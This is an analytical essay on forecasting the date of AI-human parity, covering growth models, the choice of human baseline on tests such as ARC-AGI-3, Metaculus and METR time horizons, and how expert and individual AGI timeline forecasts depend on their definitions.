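For the first D years after parity, AI versions from before parity do the engineering, so the engineers' intelligence is finite and already fixed. This limits the growth rate, so A is still finite when the period ends. The versions from that period then do the engineering for the next D years, and so on. A could reach infinity only if the growth rate became infinite during one of these periods, which cannot happen.

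Growth can still be extremely fast. In the version that Li and colleagues analyse, with a three-month delay and their central estimates, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Under exponential growth, the logarithm would rise by the same amount in each 6.4-month period.

The proof is for a fixed delay. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats training time as a serious obstacle, but argues that better algorithms could make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. If every generation of AI halved the time needed to produce the next, capability could again become infinite in a finite time. Some steps, such as testing an AI system before giving it research work, may have a minimum length, and any such minimum would rule this out in the growth model. AI could still reach the human level earlier than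 the fixed-rate formula predicts.

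## What human level assumes, seen in tests taken by both AI and people

Whatever shape its growth curve has, a parity forecast compares AI with one number for people, H. To choose that number, a forecaster has to settle four things:

- which ability it measures, or how to combine several abilities into one number
- whose ability it is: a typical person's, an expert's, or that of the best person or team
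- the conditions of the comparison, including time, money, tools and how often an attempt must succeed
- whether the human level will stay where it is until AI reaches it

Tests that both people and AI have taken show how far each choice can move the date.

### From under 1% to 99.9% in six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 abstract, turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Players get no instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. An AI system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs. A score of 100% means completing every level about as efficiently as the median person who completed it.

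At the launch, people could solve every game, but no frontier model reached 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The launch scores alone were not enough to calculate a parity date, because they supplied a starting level but no growth rate. Going from 0.5% to 100% takes 7.6 doublings. A forecaster who borrowed the growth rate of METR's time horizons would have put parity in early 2028 using the fastest doubling time in Time Horizon 1.1 (89 days), or in spring 2030 using the slowest (196 days). The starting level was also doubtful, because several other leading models scored close to zero, and a score of exactly zero can never reach 100% by doubling.

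ARC Prize noticed that once a frontier model has worked out how a game functions, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, which helps to explain the jump. Scores on such a test can stay near zero while capability rises, then climb steeply, as on an ECI benchmark with a high slope. A score near zero is therefore a poor measure of the distance to parity.

The 99.9% came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up, which carries forward only the notes that the model keeps. The adapted set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Scores also varied with how much the model was set to reason. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard set-up but never fell below 96.7% on the adapted one.

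In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up. AI had therefore reached the human baseline on the adapted set-up but not on the standard one. No constant growth rate fits the standard scores, which doubled almost seven times in six months and then rose by a third of a doubling in the next two.

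ARC Prize uses the standard set-up to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games in that set-up. The adapted set-up seems at least as fair for comparing models with people, because human players remember what they were thinking two moves ago, and preserved reasoning is the closest thing a model has to that memory. But the human players had no scratch pad and could not run code. In a third set-up, GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs, and it built route-finders and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

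The answer also depends on which resource one counts. With the adapted set-up and the most reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

People were still cheaper than AI. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they solved. They solved 42% of their attempts at the public games, so each solved game cost about $35. At that rate, solving all 135 games once would cost roughly $4,700. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, about four times as much, and covered only some of the games. At electricity prices, the energy a person's brain uses during a game costs less than a tenth of a cent.

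### Which people AI has to match

The claim that people could solve every ARC-AGI-3 game is about people collectively. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they played. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that proved too difficult, and at least two people solved each remaining game. On the 25 public games, people made 342 attempts and succeeded in 145. In 15 of the 25, fewer than half of the players succeeded. An AI system that solved 60% of these games would beat the typical player but fall well short of the 100% that people solved collectively.

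The efficiency baseline has the opposite bias, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. Until April 2026, ARC Prize used an even stricter baseline, the second-best human player on each level. It switched to the median player because one lucky early choice could make the second-best result nearly impossible to match. The switch and a change to the maximum score per level together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, when no model was close to the human level.

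METR's timed contractors, who are skilled but new to the project, are another possible group. The forecasting platform Metaculus offers a wider choice of groups. It compares AI bots with ten professional forecasters on the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions form a team. Metaculus combines the forecasts within the bot team and within the professional team, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

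The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
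| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A straight line through the bots' scores in the first four rounds falls by 3.5 points a quarter. If that trend had continued, the bots would have moved further from parity, but by the next round they had almost caught up. The early decline may have been noise. Metaculus thinks the bots' true level could have been about −15 throughout those four rounds.

The professionals led in summer 2026, but the result was a statistical tie (p = 0.935), which does not prove that the teams were equal. In spring, the 95% interval for the score difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could have been anywhere from almost five points better to more than two points worse. They scored higher on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

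Individual results favour people more than team results do. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer, four did. Small teams of bots did better than the top bot alone. In spring, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2 against the professional team, while the top bot scored −4.51. Adding weaker bots cancelled the gain, and Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.08. Anyone forecasting the date of parity therefore has to choose which AI to compare as well as which people. In summer 2026, the top ten bots as a team matched the professionals, but the best single bot still trailed the best single professional.

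*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025, language models did better than the median member of the public on ForecastBench, a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They still trailed superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. The Brier score is the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities, so lower is better. The institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Measuring AI against superforecasters instead of the median person seems to have moved the parity date on this test back by most of a year.

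The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and bots, shows how much a bot's relative standing depends on which entrants it is compared with. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus's own bots placed 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. Among the 54 entrants who had forecast on most of the questions, 33rd place was in the bottom half.

Specialised bots did better. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). While that Cup was still running, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, likened such results to exhibition matches and considered them weaker evidence than strict head-to-head contests. De Neufville works with Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring Cup, so this caution runs against the author's own interest. Alexander (2026), in *The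 AI Forecasting Agenda*, makes the stronger claim that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. Metaculus's team results support this claim better than its individual rankings do.

### One ability or many

Alexander's claim covers only traditional questions, such as whether a party will win the next election. It is still unclear how well AI answers conditional questions, such as how that party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI may therefore reach parity at different times for different skills, even within forecasting.

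The differences are larger in AI research. In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements to include tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At about the same time, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about a work week.

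Models are getting better at designing tests. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is evidently below the level at which a model would be useful to METR's own staff, so passing it is still far from matching a good researcher.

METR (2026) had already seen the same unevenness in June, when it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly says that when progress is easy to check, agents can finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they are much weaker at strategic judgment and at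 modelling an opponent.

One likely reason is that nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice, which makes reinforcement learning harder to apply. Forecasters face the same problem, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Without a trend, forecasters have no growth rate to put into the formula, so they can't calculate a date for parity in judgment even if they know the exact human baseline.

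Some definitions of AGI score abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. The paper lists ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and the storage of long-term memories, each worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

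OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through their total scores reaches 100% in early 2029, and an exponential reaches it in mid-2027. But each ability can add at most 10% to the total, so the total can't reach 100% until the slowest ability reaches the human level. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, so their scores can't be used to calculate a growth rate for that ability.

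ARC Prize's definition is stricter because it has no fixed list and requires a system to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This is partly why ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, although the model beat the human baseline for efficiency. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

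### Average, first and last crossing

The date of parity depends heavily on how parity is defined. Suppose that AI's coding ability starts at 50% of the human level and doubles every year, while its judgment starts at 12.5% and doubles every two years.

| Meaning of parity | Years to parity | Coding on that date | Judgment on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ability reaches the human level | 1.0 | 100% | 18% |
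| Average of the two levels is 100% | 1.8 | 177% | 23% |
| Average of the two logarithms reaches the human level | 2.7 | 317% | 31% |
| Last ability reaches the human level | 6.0 | 3,200% | 100% |

If parity means that the average ability reaches 100% of the human level, AI gets there while its judgment is still less than a quarter of the human level, because its surplus in coding offsets the deficit. That surplus may not help anyone who needs good judgment. Capping each ability at 100%, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, keeps a surplus in one from offsetting a deficit in another, and the average then reaches 100% only after six years.

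In symbols, if ability i has starting level Ai, human baseline Hi and growth rate ri, the dates of the first and last crossings are

t_first = the smallest value of ln(Hi/Ai)/ri

t_last = the largest value of ln(Hi/Ai)/ri

These two dates have an advantage over those based on averages because, like the parity date for a single ability, they stay the same on any scale that preserves order. Squaring every coding score, for example, preserves order but moves the parity date for the average of the logarithms from 2.7 years away to 2.0.

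The weakness of dating parity by the first or last ability to reach human level is that the date depends on how many abilities are on the list. Suppose each ability is equally likely to reach human level at any time in the next ten years, independently of the others. With two abilities, the first reaches it after 3.3 years on average and the last after 6.7. With ten, the averages are 0.9 and 9.1 years. Adding abilities to a definition of AGI therefore tends to delay the date, even if AI itself has not changed.

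### People who work with AI

A recorded human baseline stays fixed because nobody repeats the test. ARC-AGI-3's players saw each game once and would presumably have done better with practice or AI help. If the baseline is people working with AI, the formula for a moving baseline applies.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gives an idea of how fast that baseline might rise. In this pilot experiment, METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had AI, the experiment did not measure how far assisted people outperform people working alone.

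Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and METR published the result on November 30, so less than ten months separated the two models. A 1.8-fold gain in that time means the baseline's growth rate, g, is at least 0.7 per year. AI's time horizon grows at 2.3 per year and would reach an ordinary work-month in July 2027. If a work-month instead means what an assisted person can do in a month, and assisted people keep speeding up at 0.7 per year from November 2026, AI would reach it in October 2027.

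The true delay could be shorter, because making a program run faster is the kind of easily checked work that AI does best. It could also be longer, because the calculation leaves out any lead that assisted people already had in November.

People who are free to hand all the work to AI should do at least as well as AI alone. In this comparison, AI alone can therefore match AI-assisted people once the people no longer add anything, but it can outperform them only if their involvement makes the results worse.

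The human baseline in the forecasting contests may already include help from AI. De Neufville writes that top human forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the ten Metaculus professionals did the same, the summer tie was between AI and people using AI, and AI may have passed unaided professionals earlier.

### The case for keeping one threshold

The choice of human baseline matters less when AI improves quickly. A tenfold difference between two forecasters' baselines moves the parity date by five years at Kendiukhov's doubling time of 18 months, but by only one year at the 3.6 months of METR's latest trend. On ForecastBench, AI crossed the gap between the median person and superforecasters in about a year or less.

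A single threshold is also a reasonable summary if abilities improve together. METR found similar trends in several fields, which suggests that they do. If abilities grow at the same rate, the delays between one reaching human level and the next are constant, so one date and a list of delays would describe them all.

A single threshold is also easier to test than several. ARC Prize published its human baseline before any model came close, and anyone could check when GPT-6 Astra passed it. A forecaster with ten thresholds and no rule for combining them can nearly always point to one that AI has crossed and another it has not.

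All three arguments work best for a named test with a stated group of people and set-up. They are weaker for human-level intelligence in general, because growth rates probably differ between abilities and forecasters don't know some of these rates. In December 2026, a forecaster could use METR's trend to estimate when AI would complete month-long software tasks, but had no comparable trend to estimate when its research judgment would match a person's.

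## What experts forecast, and how the definition changes their dates

Forecasters who have no trend to extend can ask experts for a date. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

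*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's most recent forecasts of when AGI will arrive, made in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute fixed the baseline for human performance at its 2025 level.

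The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date under the same assumption was 2047. Including the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree by 2100, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

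A footnote to the same article defines AGI differently, as AI that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a profession can be far better than someone at the 90th percentile, so AI could meet the two definitions at quite different dates.

### An exact threshold still leaves nine years of disagreement

The institute also asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Everyone had the same threshold and starting level (an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours), so the nine-year spread reflects different expectations about growth.

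Those expectations don't fit a constant growth rate. The median expert forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, well before the experts' median date of 2030. The public's forecast of three hours by the end of 2026 implies eight hours by the end of 2027, ten years before the date they gave. Either the respondents expected a sharp slowdown or they answered the two questions without comparing them.

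METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, three days before the survey closed. Most of the progress the experts expected by December had already happened.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

An older survey, from October 2023, shows how much the wording of a question can change the date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey was probably the largest of AI researchers at the time.

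In one question, respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, they estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, they were told to disregard whether anyone would adopt the machines and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

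The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years between the two dates.

In an exponential model, no reasonable difference between two human baselines would explain a 69-year gap between the forecast dates. With an 18-month doubling time, 69 years is 46 doublings, so the second baseline would have to be about 70 trillion times as high as the first.

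Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. First, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. That seems too small a difference to explain a gap of seven decades, unless many respondents thought such a disruption likely. Second, before answering the question about occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Reading about jobs may also make people think more readily of physical work or of how slowly employers change. The survey didn't test these explanations separately.

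The same conflict appears for a single job. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the survey gave a 25% chance that AI could do every task by the early 2030s, but a median chance of 5% that it could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Doing every task includes doing that job, so it can't be more likely. Some of the difference may come from how the researchers combined the answers.

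### Asking for a year or a probability

In another experiment, Grace and colleagues varied the form of the question. They asked half of the respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. They asked the other half for the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The 50% date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

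That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wording of the question doesn't explain the move, because both surveys used both forms. The 2022 combined forecast was 37 years away, and even the later of the two 2023 answers was closer than that.

The headline date also depends on the statistical method. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, which need not be the middle respondent's own 50% date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

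About 15% of the people contacted took part. Grace, who leads the survey, notes in its methodology FAQ that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a more representative sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. Selection is a bigger problem in narrower groups. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* suggests that choosing people concerned about AI probably also skews the timelines, though less than it skews the level of concern.

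### Why a survey can't supply the growth rate

The date "2047" alone doesn't show whether a respondent expects fast progress towards a distant human level or slow progress towards a near one. The survey does measure how widely informed opinion varies. The average curve gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Grace and colleagues came closer to measuring growth when they asked respondents how much of the way to human level their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would reach human level in another twenty at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 years when the researchers asked for the date directly.

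This forecast assumes linear progress, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, while 17% said it had been faster in the first. Acceleration would shorten the 19-year estimate. Each respondent also had to decide what counted as a third of the distance, so the answers are opinions about progress rather than measurements.

### Forecasts from 2026 and their thresholds

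Individual forecasters often give much earlier dates than these surveys. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published new forecasts in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). One of its milestones is a superhuman AI researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A harder milestone is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

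The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said the same month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later date in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on November 27. Kurzweil made his forecast of 2029 in 2005.

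| Forecaster | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | Matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | Matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kurzweil | Software matches human ability | 2029 |
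| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| LEAP experts | 90th-percentile professional, non-physical work | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

A lower threshold can't be reached after a higher one, so if a forecaster with an easier threshold gives a later date, the disagreement must be about more than the definition. The LEAP expert panel's threshold, outperforming a professional at the 90th percentile, is easier than Lifland and colleagues' threshold of outperforming the top experts, but the panel's date is more than twenty years later. The panel's conditions on cost and commercial availability might add a few years, but hardly twenty. The panel also answered in spring, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

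Erdil also expects slower progress than Lifland and colleagues. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while they gave at least a 35% chance that AI would reach a similar threshold a year earlier. The ten-year gap between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 is harder to interpret, because full automation may include physical jobs and matching experts does not.

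*AGI 2027*, a prediction in the investor Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report 2026, has no stated threshold. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score it a year later. The report does score its other predictions, and lists two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved mainly because of evidence about the rate of AI progress. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all of the authors expected one in 2027. The biggest single reason they gave was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast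 as before.

From that estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. Their new methods all use the same threshold for a superhuman researcher, but give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They describe their analysis of why the old model failed as highly preliminary. The dates also depend heavily on one company. The speed-up across all developers is smaller, and Google DeepMind's index is steady, which are both reasons to expect somewhat later dates.

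The threshold can be uncertain too. The group's original model predicted when an automated coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon such a coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

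The parity formula lets us compare the effects of uncertainty about the threshold and about the doubling time. In METR's latest trend, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, requiring a horizon of three work-years instead of one delays parity by six months. Keeping the threshold at one work-year but assuming a doubling time of seven months delays it by about 19 months.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

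Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to eighteen.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the top score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It was already 94% in September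 2026.

Todd attributes many of the early errors to the choice of growth rate. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

Forecasts for a single year can be much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on five benchmarks related to AI research. Many of the respondents were junior AI professionals who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, so people who expected human-level AI fairly early did not necessarily overestimate the next year's progress.

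In January, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, that implies a doubling time of 5.8 months. Her 20th and 80th percentile forecasts, about 15 and 40 hours, imply doubling times of 8.3 and 4.4 months. In March she guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours, which would require a doubling time of about three months or less.

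In November, METR reported a horizon of one work week, or 40 hours. That is three doublings in twelve months, or one every four months. At that pace, the horizon would be about 50 hours at the end of December, somewhat above Cotra's 80th percentile. On these figures, AI reached her January median forecast around the end of August, four months early.

In March, Cotra also questioned whether longer horizons would remain useful thresholds. A one-hour task is hard to divide, but people usually split a year-long software project into pieces for different people. If AI could do the same, systems that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some of them acting as managers. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. If it did work, a forecaster interested in year-long projects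 could use 80 hours as the human baseline instead of 2,000. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would reach an 80-hour 50% horizon in March 2027, rather than a 2,000-hour one in July 2028, although finishing 80-hour tasks reliably would take longer.
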